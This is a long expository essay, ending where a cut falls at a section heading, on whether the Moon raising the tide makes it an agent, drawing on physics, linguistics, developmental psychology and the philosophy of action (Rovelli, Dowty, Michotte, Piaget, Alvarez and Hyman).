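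The Moon makes no choices, although it is involved in a great deal of dissipation. Tidal friction turns about 3.2 terawatts into heat, which at 300 K would be enough energy for roughly 10³³ binary choices a second. But the Moon's large-scale past leaves it only one large-scale future on any ordinary timescale. The number of possible futures, N, is therefore 1, so the amount of choice, log₂ N, is zero.

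### Choice without purpose

In Rovelli's model, nothing matters to the agent. The hot system may warm the third part of the world or the seventh, but neither result is a success or a failure, and the system wouldn't try again after either one. The model therefore has no norm, meaning a standard by which the system's activity can succeed or fail for the system itself. It explains how one past can lead to several futures and why this branching runs forwards in time, but it doesn't explain purpose.

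Rovelli's test for choice also classifies things oddly if we care about purpose. He excludes the thermostat because its mechanism is predictable, but counts the coin toss as a choice. A chess program picks its moves by following rules, so it is an internal agent in the 2020 paper, and he says its choice produces no entropy. He would say the same of a person whose values fully account for what she does. The better a goal explains what something does, the less that thing resembles the model's independent agent.

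Rovelli has a good reply to part of this. The 2020 paper tries to explain how an agent can be independent without breaking physical laws, why it affects the future, and where the information in a choice comes from. None of these questions is about goals. In the 2023 paper, he says human choice involves far more complex mechanisms in addition to the thermodynamic ones. In the 2022 paper, he describes living agents as working out the consequences of their possible actions. On this reading, the model covers only the physical preconditions of agency, and a theory of purpose would have to add the rest.

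The chess program remains a problem for this reply, because it seems to pursue a goal without making the unpredictable kind of choice the model explains. A real chess computer gives off a lot of heat, but it doesn't need that heat to make its moves unpredictable. The model therefore gives preconditions for open choices, which are not quite the same as those for purposive agency.

Even for open choices, the temperature difference only stands in for something more general. A person in a sauna is cooler than the air around her but can still decide to leave, because she runs on chemical energy from food. Rovelli suggests in the memory paper that his scheme could probably be extended to chemical and pressure differences, but he doesn't work this out.

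### Agents that model their surroundings

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, criticise Rovelli's notion of agency as so thin that it is hard to see why anyone should distinguish it from simple interaction. This objection is strong against his wide sense of "agent", but weaker against his independent agents, which are a much smaller class.

They propose a definition that excludes more without requiring perception, intention or consciousness. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in order to interact with them again. The model can be as simple as sorting incoming information into categories, but an agent must organise the information and use it in what it does next, not merely store it. More complex agents have feedback between their models, and the most complex can use their own history to simulate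 situations they have never met.

The Moon carries information about its surroundings. Its craters record impacts, and its rock flexes as its distance from the Earth changes during the month. The flexing affects what happens next, because the Earth's pull on the Moon depends slightly on the Moon's shape. A generous reader could call this a model that the Moon uses. Barzegar and colleagues allow that a whole body, not just a brain, can do the modelling if its activity varies with what happens around it.

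But this uses the word "model" too loosely. An old crater doesn't prepare the Moon for the next meteorite, and the flexing is just rock responding to the forces on it. The Moon doesn't appear to sort information for later use, so it probably isn't an agent under that definition.

It is harder to be sure of this because their account could count much smaller things as agents. They first say that an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts, while a system of four electrons might have enough structure. They then allow that even a single electron could count if it categorised its interactions by position and spin, which they admit is counterintuitive. They would add that the electron must also use these categories in later interactions, but they give no clear test for whether a system uses a model or is simply changed by what happens to it. Without one, it is hard to explain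 why an electron might qualify and the Moon could not.

Their account is also frame-dependent. They say that whether something has parts depends on the theory used to describe it. An astronomer who treats the Moon as a single point with mass rules it out as an agent from the start, but a geologist who studies its layers of rock does not. They accept this and call their account perspectival.

Neither paper seems to have started much debate. Rovelli's 2023 paper doesn't discuss the minimalist account. The online archive PhilArchive lists that account under Margoni and Barzegar (2023) and shows no citations of it, though such counts are often incomplete.

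Quantum mechanics has a parallel dispute about observers. On the relational interpretation, any physical system can be an observer and any interaction can be a measurement, so the Moon could observe the sea. In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans rejects this and reserves the word "observer" for embodied agents with particular physical abilities and limits.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell give a much stricter physical account in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which doesn't discuss Rovelli's 2020 paper or the minimalist account. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus imagines the likely results of each and picks the option she prefers. Adlam et al. set aside thermostats and other simple cases because they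 want to know what physics the human kind of decision requires.

Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent has to copy information from its surroundings into a model, and then copy the model to try out each action. The no-cloning theorem of quantum theory rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. They argue that imperfect copies aren't reliable enough, and that even an unlimited supply of perfect copies wouldn't let a purely quantum system reliably pick the best action. On their account, agency is possible only where interaction with the environment has made information stable enough to copy. Four electrons in a purely quantum state would therefore not be an agent. The Moon is large enough to avoid the quantum problem, but it has no alternative actions to compare.

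## When people call a thing an agent: language and experiments

Physicists can define "agent" to suit the problem they are working on. Ordinary speakers have no agreed definition, but they make similar distinctions whenever they describe one thing doing something to another. Linguists call the part a thing plays in such a description its semantic role. In "Anna opened the door with a key", Anna is the agent, the door is the patient and the key is the instrument.

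"The wind opened the door" is harder to classify. Charles Fillmore, whose 1968 essay *The Case for Case* popularized semantic roles, defined the agent as a typically animate instigator and grouped inanimate forces with instruments. Grimm, in *The Bounds of Subjecthood*, points out that the wind doesn't behave like an instrument, because it doesn't appear in phrases beginning with "with", as in "Anna opened the door with the wind". Many linguists therefore give the wind a separate role, called force, for inanimate things that cause a change without anyone using them.

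The Moon in "the Moon raised the tide" also looks like a force. "Someone raised the tide with the Moon" would only make sense in a myth, while "the Moon raised the tide with its gravity" sounds fine.

Linguists disagree about whether a force is a kind of agent or an alternative to one. Cruse (1973), in *Some thoughts on agentivity*, complained that they couldn't even agree on simple verbs. John Lyons treated the subject of "see" as an agent, for example, but Fillmore and Jeffrey Gruber did not. Ježek (2025), in *Lexical vs. compositional Agency*, requires an agent to be animate and sentient, to act voluntarily, and to have a goal, which rules out the wind and the Moon. She acknowledges that chemical agents, natural forces and machines make these requirements controversial. She says that, to her knowledge, no set of semantic roles yet includes an artificial agent.

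Ježek distinguishes two senses of "agent". In linguistics, an agent is a role that something plays in an event. In DOLCE, a formal classification of the kinds of things there are, an agent is a physical object with intentions, beliefs and desires, and it is still an agent when it is doing nothing. The three-line argument about the Moon starts from something like the linguistic sense, but readers can easily take its conclusion in the DOLCE sense.

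### Testing "the Moon raised the tide"

Cruse tests for agents by rephrasing a sentence to begin "What X did was". His examples include the wind blowing a tree down and a computer calculating a correlation coefficient. "What the Moon did was raise the tide" sounds just as natural, so the Moon counts as an agent by this test.

Not every inanimate subject fits the phrase "what X did was". Grimm gives the example of a tank that backed into a tree, so that a branch hit its machine gun and set it off. "The branch hit the gun" sounds fine, but "What the branch did was hit the gun" sounds odd.

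Cruse thought that a subject could pass the test for any of four reasons. It might exercise its will, like someone who deliberately drifts downstream, or use its own internal energy, like a runner. It might start an action by giving an order, like a warder who marches prisoners across a yard. Or it might exert force because of its position or motion, like a bullet that smashes a collarbone. The Moon qualifies for the same reason as the bullet. It doesn't use its own internal energy as the runner does, because the Earth's rotation supplies the energy of the tide.

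Two stricter tests add a purpose with "in order to" or an adverb such as "deliberately". "The Moon raised the tide in order to flood the harbour" and "the Moon deliberately raised the tide" are grammatical, but they make sense only if the Moon is a character in a story. The table compares the Moon with some other subjects. The judgement about "What X did was" for the branch comes from Grimm, and the rest are rough ones that a reader can check by ear.

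| Sentence | "What X did was" | "in order to" | "deliberately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The branch hit the gun | no | no | no |
| The Moon raised the tide | yes | no | no |
| The thermostat turned on the heating | yes | yes | no |
| The spider spun a web | yes | yes | doubtful |
| The engineer raised the water level | yes | yes | yes |

These results fit the distinctions between causal influence, purposive agency and intentional agency fairly well. English speakers evidently have both a causal and a purposive notion of doing something, and they switch between them without noticing. But the tests are about what it makes sense to say, and "in order to" doesn't reliably show whose purpose is involved. A lighthouse flashes in order to warn ships, but the purpose belongs to the people who built it, and the same could be true of the thermostat.

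Some languages use grammar to mark whether the subject is in control. Ježek describes a verb in Tsova-Tush, a language of the Caucasus, for losing one's footing and falling. With one case suffix on the subject, the verb means "slide", which the speaker presents as controlled, and with another it means "slip". English speakers would usually have to choose a different verb or add an adverb.

### Agents by degree

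David Dowty tried to avoid the argument over where agents stop by making agency in language a matter of degree. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, sets out his 1991 theory. Dowty lists five properties that a verb can require of the thing it describes, and the more of them it requires, the more agent-like that thing is:

- it takes part voluntarily;
- it is sentient or perceives something;
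- it causes an event or a change in something else;
- it moves relative to something else;
- it exists independently of the event (Dowty wasn't sure that this one belonged).

"Assassinate" requires its subject to have all five of Dowty's agent properties. "Raise" requires only two, causing a change and existing independently, so the Moon has two of the five in "the Moon raised the tide". The Moon also moves, but Dowty counts only what follows from the verb, and a thing can raise something without moving. Dowty has a matching list for patients, which includes undergoing a change and being causally affected, and the tide has both. The participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject, so the theory correctly predicts that English speakers say "the Moon raised the tide" rather than "the tide raised the Moon".

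Dowty meant his theory to explain why verbs have the subjects they do, so the Moon's score does not measure how much agency it has. The subject of "see" also scores low, because a person can see something without willing or causing anything, but that person is otherwise a full agent.

Having to choose a subject can also make a symmetrical interaction look one-sided. Dowty notes that "Kim and Sandy collided" implies that both were moving, while "Kim collided with Sandy" requires only Kim to have moved. "The Moon attracts the Earth" similarly makes the Moon sound active, although "the Earth attracts the Moon" describes the same pair of equal forces.

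Experimental evidence suggests that people judge how agent-like something is partly from grammar. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects of ordinary sentences as more agent-like than the objects, using Dowty's properties. They did the same with nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg", rating the rom as more agent-like than the zarg. They knew nothing about roms, so they could only have been relying on the form of the sentence. Grammar might also explain some of the appeal of calling the Moon an agent.

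Martin, Schäfer and Pinon find a subtler difference between inanimate agents and people who control what they do. They argue that when a person intentionally changes something, the verb can cover her action as well as the change, so the event can begin before the change does. With an inanimate agent, the event begins only when the change begins. An engineer working the controls of a sluice gate might truthfully say that she is raising the water level before the water starts to rise. But nobody would say that the Moon is raising the tide in a harbour until the water has started to rise.

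Scientists use "agent" in ways that require no purpose. They speak of infectious agents, and of oxidising agents, which take electrons from other substances. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman appeal to ordinary ways of speaking like these to argue that there are inanimate agents. In chemistry, the term describes a substance's role in a particular reaction. Hydrogen peroxide is an oxidising agent in most reactions, but with potassium permanganate it gives up electrons and so acts as a reducing agent. The substance an oxidising agent acts on also changes the agent, much as the Moon's orbit changes while the Moon raises the tides.

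### When people accept that water caused a delay

If people required an agent to have intentions, they should dislike sentences in which an inanimate thing causes something. In *No privileged link between intentionality and causation*, Joo, Yousif and colleagues (2022) tested this with stories about accidents. In one, a man called Tom crosses a yellow line on a railway platform and an approaching train makes an emergency stop. Some participants read that he stepped over the line deliberately, and others that he fainted and fell across it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how natural it was to say "Tom caused the train delay" or "Tom crossed the line".

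In the first experiment, with 400 participants, the average rating for the causal sentences was 6.34 when Tom acted deliberately and 4.00 when he didn't. Ratings for the sentences that didn't mention causing fell nearly as much, from 5.64 to 3.55, so the drop doesn't seem to be specific to causation.

The second experiment had 600 participants and added a version in which floodwater crosses the line and stops the train. People accepted the water as the subject about as readily as Tom acting deliberately, and much more readily than Tom unconscious. Over both kinds of sentence, the average ratings were 5.51 for the water, 5.76 for Tom acting deliberately and 3.98 for Tom unconscious. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

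Joo and colleagues suggest that "agent" works like "big". People judge whether a thing is big by the standard for its kind, so a big pen is much smaller than a small planet. In the same way, people expect a man to act with intention and knowledge, so an unconscious man falls short, but they expect water only to have an effect. This would explain why "the Moon raised the tide" sounds normal to people who would never credit the Moon with a purpose. However, all the stories had bad outcomes, and Joo and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for neutral events such as an ordinary tide.

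### Seeing one thing push another

People also seem to see causation directly in some simple events. In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed observers a black square that moved up to a stationary red square and stopped on contact. The red square then moved off at the same speed. Observers described the black square as launching the red one. If the black square kept moving after contact and the two travelled together, it seemed to push or carry the red one.

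Michotte's evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, notes that in many of his 95 experiments Michotte was the only observer or was joined by just two colleagues, and that he did no statistical analysis. White repeated and extended some of this work in 14 experiments with 100 students, who rated how far they agreed with descriptions based on Michotte's own. Some findings held up, some held up only partly, and others, including what Michotte reported about a delay between the contact and the red square's movement, did not. The launching effect itself is well established from many other studies, and infants of about six months respond to these displays as if they see one object move the other.

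People see these displays somewhat differently from how physics describes them. The forces in a collision are equal and opposite, so it would be just as accurate to say that the red square stopped the black one. White says that observers don't mention this when describing what they saw. Observers also think that the black square exerts more force.

People might call the black square the agent because it seems more forceful. *Causal agency and the perception of force* (Mayrhofer and Waldmann, 2015) tested this explanation by changing what happened before the collision. In the standard film, one ball rolls into another resting in the middle of the screen. In the altered film, the second ball starts lower down, moves up into the path of the first and stops there 0.3 seconds before the collision, as though to block it. From then on the two films are identical.

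In an online experiment with 934 people, half rated descriptions of the film and half rated the forces. The average rating for "launched", which makes the first ball the agent, fell from 8.24 out of 10 for the standard film to 6.76 for the altered one. The rating for "stopped", which makes the second ball the agent, rose from 4.61 to 5.21. The force ratings didn't change noticeably. In a second experiment, 336 people chose one description. The share who said the second ball stopped the first was 10.1 percent for the standard film and 29.8 percent for the altered one. Even the people who chose the second ball as the agent rated the first ball's force higher, at 56.1 compared with 43.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

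The second experiment excluded about 41 percent of participants, mostly because they failed a logic question or misremembered which ball left the screen, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. A reviewer suggested that people might see the second ball as the agent before the collision and the first ball as the agent during it. Mayrhofer and Waldmann reply that nobody has shown this, and that one ball can't stop another before they meet. In any case, people are more likely to call something the agent if it appears to move itself into position, even when the collision is exactly the same.

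People's belief in the Moon's influence probably does not come from the kind of impression Michotte studied. The Moon never touches the sea, and the water usually takes about six hours to rise, too slowly for anyone to see the Moon pulling it. People have to infer the connection from the timing of the tides or learn it from someone else, which is partly why Galileo could reject it.

### Reading purpose into moving shapes

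People readily see purposes as well as causes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They showed it to three groups of undergraduate women and asked the first group, of 34, to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. A typical account had two men fighting over a girl. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

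A second group of 36 was told to treat the movements as human actions. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as something like aggressive or bad-tempered, and 18 explained the fight as a quarrel between two men over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more. But this group had to answer questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", so the first group's answers are better evidence of what people do unprompted.

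Nearly everyone in the first group also said that the shapes moved the door, never the reverse, although on the screen the door and a triangle just moved together. The viewers used a causal notion of agency to decide what moved the door and a purposive one to explain why.

Heider and Simmel made their film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures, so any purposes behind the movements were Heider and Simmel's. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) goes a little too far in describing viewers as almost inevitably taking the shapes for rational agents with beliefs and desires. Some viewers may only have found stories the easiest way to describe the film. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. Even if the viewers were speaking loosely, the pattern of movement was enough to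 prompt talk of purposes that the shapes didn't have.

In a 1995 study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues looked for the cue that makes infants expect a goal. They repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed the small circle either going straight to the large one or making the same jump as before. Infants look longer at things they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump, even though they had seen it many times. Infants in a comparison group, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such preference.

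Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect a thing with a goal to reach it efficiently, given the obstacles around it. They call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. It doesn't require infants to think about what the thing believes or wants, so it involves only purposive agency, which is less demanding than intentional agency. Infants can attribute goals even to things that have no face and don't look alive. In a 2008 experiment, Csibra found that infants of six and a half months attributed a goal to a plain box, provided that it slightly varied its route.

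The Moon would do badly on this test. It keeps to its orbit whatever the water below does, even when a continent blocks the tide. An infant who could watch this would have little reason to think the Moon was trying to raise the sea. But efficient movement is only a cue, since the circle moved that way with no goal of its own, along a path an animator had drawn. Formal measures of goal-directedness have a related problem.

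### Why children say the Moon follows them

The Moon does seem to respond to people, which is another cue of agency. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, first published in French in 1926, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported interviews in which young children told him that the Moon follows them when they walk and stops when they stop. He asked one boy which of them the Moon would follow if they were both walking, and the boy couldn't decide. Older children usually said that the Moon only seems to follow people.

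The Moon seems to follow a walking child because it is so far away. She passes the houses on her street, but walking 100 metres changes the Moon's direction by only about 15 millionths of a degree, so it appears to stay beside her. If a nearby object stayed beside her like this, she could reasonably conclude that it was following her.

Piaget also asked children which things are alive, and divided their answers into four stages. The youngest children counted anything that does something, which is close to the bare definition of agency. One child said that a candle is alive while it is giving light. At the second stage, children counted anything that moves, and at the third, only things that move by themselves, which still included the Moon and the wind. At the fourth, they restricted life to animals, or to animals and plants. Piaget took such answers as evidence that young children are animists,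 meaning that they attribute life and consciousness to inanimate things.

Later researchers disputed this reading. The anthropologist Margaret Mead reported in 1932 that children of the Manus people, in what is now Papua New Guinea, mostly explained puzzling events without appealing to spirits or living objects. Susan Carey argued in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that young children know too little biology to understand the question "Is it alive?" as adults do. A child who says the Moon is alive might only mean that it is active or isn't dead.

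Children also do much better when the questions are simpler. In a 1988 study, Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues and vehicles, and asked whether each could go up and down a hill by itself. Most of the answers were right, even though some of the statues looked more like familiar animals than the real animals did. Young children seem to distinguish things that move themselves from things that don't, at least for objects of a familiar size. The Moon is especially hard to judge because nothing visible pushes it and a child can't examine it up close.

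### Agency as a dimension of mind

Psychologists who study how people think about minds use "agency" in a narrower sense. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner collected 2,399 completed online surveys for *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Respondents compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God. They said which character in each pair was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or making plans. The surveys covered 18 capacities.

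The ratings fell mainly along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency includes self-control, planning, memory and telling right from wrong. Respondents rated a baby high on experience and low on agency, and God high on agency and low on experience. They rated the robot moderate on agency and very low on experience.

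"Agency" here means roughly the capacity for self-control and planning, so a low score doesn't imply that a thing lacks goals. A frog catching a fly clearly has a goal, but respondents gave it little agency. The Moon wasn't one of the characters, but it would presumably have scored close to zero on both dimensions. That would show only that people don't think it plans or feels, which is consistent with their saying that it raises the tide.

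The number of dimensions also depends on how researchers ask. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) had people judge 40 capacities in beings such as a beetle and a robot, and found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Planning and self-control did not form a separate agency dimension. Whatever the number of dimensions, the ratings describe how people imagine each character, so an atheist can agree that God would be better at planning than a frog without believing that God plans anything.

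## Philosophical arguments that inanimate things are agents

In *Agents and their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman argue that inanimate things can be genuine agents, as acid is when it dissolves a lump of zinc and the Sun is when it bleaches a curtain. If they are right, "the Moon raises the tide" can be literally true, unlike "the Sun rises", which is a loose way of describing the Earth's rotation.

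### Acting as the exercise of a causal power

Alvarez and Hyman argue that an agent is something or someone that makes things happen. To make something happen is to cause an event of some kind, which means exercising a power to cause events of that kind. So to act is to exercise a causal power. Acid has the power to dissolve zinc and exercises it when the two meet, so the acid acts. The argument doesn't require an agent to be alive, make choices or have intentions. Alvarez and Hyman don't discuss the Moon, but it has the power to raise tides on the Earth and exercises it, so by the same reasoning it is an agent.

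Someone who thinks that agency requires intention will reject the opening step, that whatever makes things happen is an agent. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman defends this step with an argument about verbs. If acting required intention, he says, "grind" would mean one thing when a cook grinds meat and another when a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, but it means the same in both cases. We assume that the Pope was wearing clothes when he walked across St Peter's Square, though clothes are not part of the meaning of "walked". In the same way, we can assume that a man who built a shed knew what he was doing without intention being part of the meaning of "built".

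This shows that a verb like "raise" doesn't imply intention. It doesn't quite show that acting doesn't imply intention, because a verb can describe both actions and things that aren't actions without changing its meaning. "Breathe" means the same for a diver timing her breaths and for a man in a coma, but that doesn't settle whether the man is acting.

Alvarez and Hyman also draw on earlier defenders of natural powers. Anthony Kenny wrote that wherever we can speak of natural kinds, we can speak of natural agency. Hyman thinks even this is too narrow, since a synthetic detergent cleans as well as soap does. Kenny also warned that it can be hard to say exactly which inanimate thing is the agent. This warning applies to the Moon, since a high tide depends on the Moon's mass, the Earth's rotation and the shape of the sea floor.

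### The Moon's action, its result and its consequences

Earlier philosophers who thought that things are caused by people themselves, and not only by events inside them, often said that agents cause their own actions. This leads to a regress. If Anna causes her action of raising her arm, we can ask whether her causing it is also an action. If it is, she must cause that too, and so on without end.

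Alvarez and Hyman avoid the regress by saying that an agent causes the result of an action, and that the action is the causing of that result. Following Georg Henrik von Wright, they use "result" for the event that the agent causes and "consequences" for the effects of that event. When the Sun melts some chocolate, the result is the chocolate's melting, and a stain on the tablecloth is a consequence.

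With the tide, the Moon's action is raising the sea, and the result is that the sea rises. If a boat then floats off a mudbank, that is a consequence. The Moon doesn't cause its own raising of the sea, so there is no regress here either.

The distinction also gives Alvarez and Hyman a way to count actions. Two descriptions pick out the same action if, and only if, the result is the same event. If this morning's tide was the highest of the year, then in raising it the Moon also raised the year's highest tide, and this was one action because there was one rise. Slowing the Earth's rotation is a different action with a different result. The Moon does it partly by raising a tide, as someone might open a trap by pulling a lever. (Donald Davidson disagreed about such cases, and held that the person who opens a trap by pulling a lever performs only one action.)

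They call an action basic if its result isn't a consequence of another action by the same agent. By this test, raising the water in a harbour probably isn't a basic action for the Moon. The Moon accelerates water across a whole ocean, and the resulting flow raises the level in the harbour. Accelerating the water is the better candidate.

It is less obvious where and when the Moon acts. Alvarez and Hyman discuss a case in which a queen poisons a king in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Horsholm on Thursday. They say she killed him in Denmark that week, which is vague enough to cover both events. Similarly, we might say that the Moon raised a harbour's tide in the North Atlantic this morning. The Moon would then be acting a long way from where it is, as the Sun does when it bleaches a curtain. This answer is also compatible with Newton's view that something must carry the Moon's pull to the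 Earth, since an agent can act by means of other things.

Hyman's definition of action includes causing a change but not preventing one, so holding one's breath isn't an action in his sense. Under this definition, the Earth acted on the Moon when it slowed the Moon's rotation. Keeping the Moon tidally locked is an action only when the Earth turns it back after a disturbance.

### Do inanimate things only react?

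Richard Taylor, in *Action and Purpose* (1966), reserved the word "agent" for things that move themselves, namely animals, people and God. He held that inanimate matter is always the patient, the thing acted on. Alvarez and Hyman reply that agent and patient are roles in a particular interaction, so a boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one. They also suspect that Taylor's view is appealing because we think of things like sticks and stones. It is much less attractive when applied to acid, radium, a volcano or the Sun.

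They also borrow a point from Rom Harré and Edward Madden's *Causal Powers*. Whatever a thing does depends partly on its own nature and partly on its circumstances, and this is true even of a person's actions. The thing looks active if we emphasise its nature and passive if we emphasise its circumstances.

The Moon is a weaker example than the ones Alvarez and Hyman choose. Radium gives off radiation because of what happens inside its own atoms, almost regardless of its surroundings. The Moon's mass helps cause the tide, but the tide also needs an ocean, a small enough distance, and a planet that doesn't always keep the same face towards the Moon. So one could accept that radium is active and still place the Moon closer to sticks and stones. Harré and Madden's point implies only that there is no sharp line between things like radium and things like sticks and stones.

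The Earth's rotation supplies the tide's energy, which might seem to support Taylor. John Locke made a similar objection to treating ordinary bodies as active. He argued that when one ball hits another, the first only passes on motion it already had. He thought we get the idea of producing motion from willing our own bodies to move.

Hyman answers that one ball can't literally hand its motion to another. When a bus driver takes children from school to a playing field, the children who get off are the same ones who got on, but there is no fact about whether the second ball's motion is the same motion the first ball had. And if producing motion meant increasing the total amount in the world, every human action would have to be a miracle, because the conservation of energy applies to people too.

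This reply supports the case that the Moon is an agent. An engineer who opens a sluice gate floods the field, even though she supplies hardly any of the water's energy. Likewise, the Moon could be the agent of the tide without powering it. Anyone who requires interactional asymmetry for agency can still count the lack of power against the Moon, but Hyman's definition doesn't require such asymmetry.

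### Choice and animism

Taylor also argued that an acid isn't an agent because it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree that this never makes sense, but they reject his conclusion because the acid can have a power without being able to choose whether to exercise it.

Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, would have sided with Taylor, since he thought that a power to do something implies a power not to do it. Alvarez later incorporated Reid's idea into her own theory. *On Action and Integration* describes the view, shared by Alvarez and Helen Steward, that human actions exercise "two-way" powers, to do something or refrain, while inanimate things have only "one-way" powers. The Moon's power is one-way because it can't pull any less hard. Taylor and Alvarez can therefore agree about what acid can do but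 disagree about whether a one-way power is enough to make something an agent.

This is partly a dispute about a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question "What makes something an action?" changes depending on what we contrast actions with. Hyman contrasts acting with undergoing a change, while many other philosophers want to distinguish intentional actions from everything else.

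Hyman argues that the dispute is about more than terminology, because philosophers who restrict "agent" to human beings don't present this as a technical usage. He says they may restrict the word if they wish, but they gain nothing by it and might as well restrict it to men. But a narrower word could be useful even if the broad one is good English. Knowing that something has a goal helps us predict what it will do when an obstacle gets in its way, whereas knowing that an agent is a man helps very little with such predictions.

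Critics also say that calling acid an agent is animistic, because it treats lifeless matter as if it had purposes. Alvarez and Hyman reply that intentional agency is just one special kind of agency. Hyman borrows an example from Peter Strawson, in which a boulder rolls down a mountain and flattens a hut. We might half imagine ourselves in the place of the boulder or the hut, but this isn't our reason for saying the boulder flattened the hut.

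The reply is convincing. The Moon can raise the tide without wanting to, just as a shark can kill without murdering. The history of astronomy also gives the reply some support, since later astronomers dropped Kepler's "animate force" but kept his claim that the Moon attracts the sea.

### Is "the Moon raises the tide" short for something else?

Roderick Chisholm accepted that people can cause things as agents, but he thought causation between inanimate objects is a relation between events or states of affairs. On his view, "the Moon raises the tide" is short for a statement about events, perhaps that the harbour's turning towards the Moon caused the water to rise. The Moon would then be an agent only figuratively.

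Alvarez and Hyman spend more time on Davidson's version of this claim, which also covers people. Davidson thought that "John killed Jim" is short for saying that something John did, such as poisoning a grapefruit, caused Jim's death. Alvarez and Hyman ask why "John's act caused Jim's death" shouldn't instead be short for "John killed Jim by doing something". Both sentences are easy to understand, so neither obviously needs the other to explain it.

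They also separate two principles that are easy to confuse:

- Every event that has a cause is caused by another event.
- Only events can cause events.

Every caused event may well have another event as a cause, but that doesn't rule out agents as causes too. When acid corrodes metal, chemical events cause the corrosion and so does the acid. The two explanations are compatible because the chemistry describes how the acid is able to corrode the metal. The acid would be ruled out as a cause only if nothing except events could cause events, and Alvarez and Hyman know of no good argument for that claim.

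According to Buckareff's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hyman holds in his 2015 book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* that events can be causes only by taking part in the actions of agents, and that agents can exercise their powers only by means of events.

These replies show that nobody has to translate "the Moon raises the tide" into a sentence about events. A strict events-only view also has difficulty explaining the Moon's role, because very little happens to the Moon while the tide comes in. Its mass stays the same and its distance barely changes while the harbour turns beneath it. The Moon's contribution is mostly a standing state, which Chisholm can account for only because he allowed for states of affairs as well as events.

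But the replies don't show that the translation would leave anything out. A physicist who knows the masses, the distances, the rotation of the Earth and the shape of the basin can predict the tide without calling anything an agent. Chisholm thought that people are different, because a description of the events inside a person seems to omit the fact that *she* acted. A description of the events involving the Moon doesn't seem to omit anything similar. So Alvarez and Hyman establish that we may call the Moon an agent, but they don't establish that we learn anything by doing so.

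### Hyman's condition about parts

Hyman's 2015 book adds an easily misread condition to the theory. Buckareff writes in his review that any agents with "functionally differentiated parts" can manifest agency, which might suggest that a thing without such parts can't be an agent. Functionally differentiated parts do different jobs for the same whole, as a heart and a kidney do for a body. The Moon has a core, a mantle and a crust, but these don't do jobs for the Moon, so on that reading it wouldn't be an agent.

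Harry Frankfurt described the problem of action as distinguishing what an agent does from what merely happens to him. *On Action and Integration* finds two problems in his discussion. The first is to distinguish causing a change from undergoing it, which Hyman's general definition covers. The second is to distinguish what a whole person does from what her parts do, as when she walks and her heart beats. Hyman's condition applies only to the second problem. He attributes an action to the whole person only when it results from her motor and cognitive systems working together to serve the ends of the organism.

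Hyman finds the same pattern in institutions. A university can award degrees, although no lecturer, exam board or office can do so alone. Its power to award them depends on its parts exercising their different powers together.

Simple agents don't need parts like these, since cyanide lacks them and is still an agent on Hyman's theory. The Moon therefore qualifies under both the 1998 and 2015 versions.

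The condition does bring out a difference between the Moon and a spider or a university, though. Hyman calls a power like the university's "non-aggregative" because it isn't just the sum of what the parts can do separately. The Moon's power to raise tides is such a sum, since each kilogram of its rock pulls on the sea independently of the others, and a Moon with half the mass at the same distance would stretch the Earth half as much. The explanation of the tide is the same whether we say that the Moon raises it or that the Moon's near and far halves raise it between them, but in explaining what a spider or a university does, it matters a great deal that the whole thing acts.

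The recent criticism concerns human thinking. *On Action and Integration* points out that doing a sum in one's head is clearly something a person does, but it needn't involve her motor system. Removing the motor system from the condition makes it too loose, because it then includes things that result from her cognitive system but that she doesn't do. For example, her brain combines the colour and shape of a ball into a single image, and she becomes upset when someone insults her. The original condition is also too loose, since fear of a snake involves both systems but isn't something she does.

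The paper proposes that the executive system must do the integrating. This system is the set of processes that hold information in memory, suppress distractions and switch between goals. Many of these processes are unconscious, so the proposal doesn't require a conscious decision. It leaves out some cases that Hyman's theory covers. For example, photosynthesis goes on in each cell of a plant without central coordination, and an anarchist commune may have no executive part.

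This criticism doesn't affect whether the Moon is an agent, because the paper doesn't challenge the definition of action as causing change. But the paper's solution relies on a system that directs behaviour towards goals. Even a theory that defines action without purpose may need purpose to explain what is distinctive about human action.

### Accounts on which making a difference is enough

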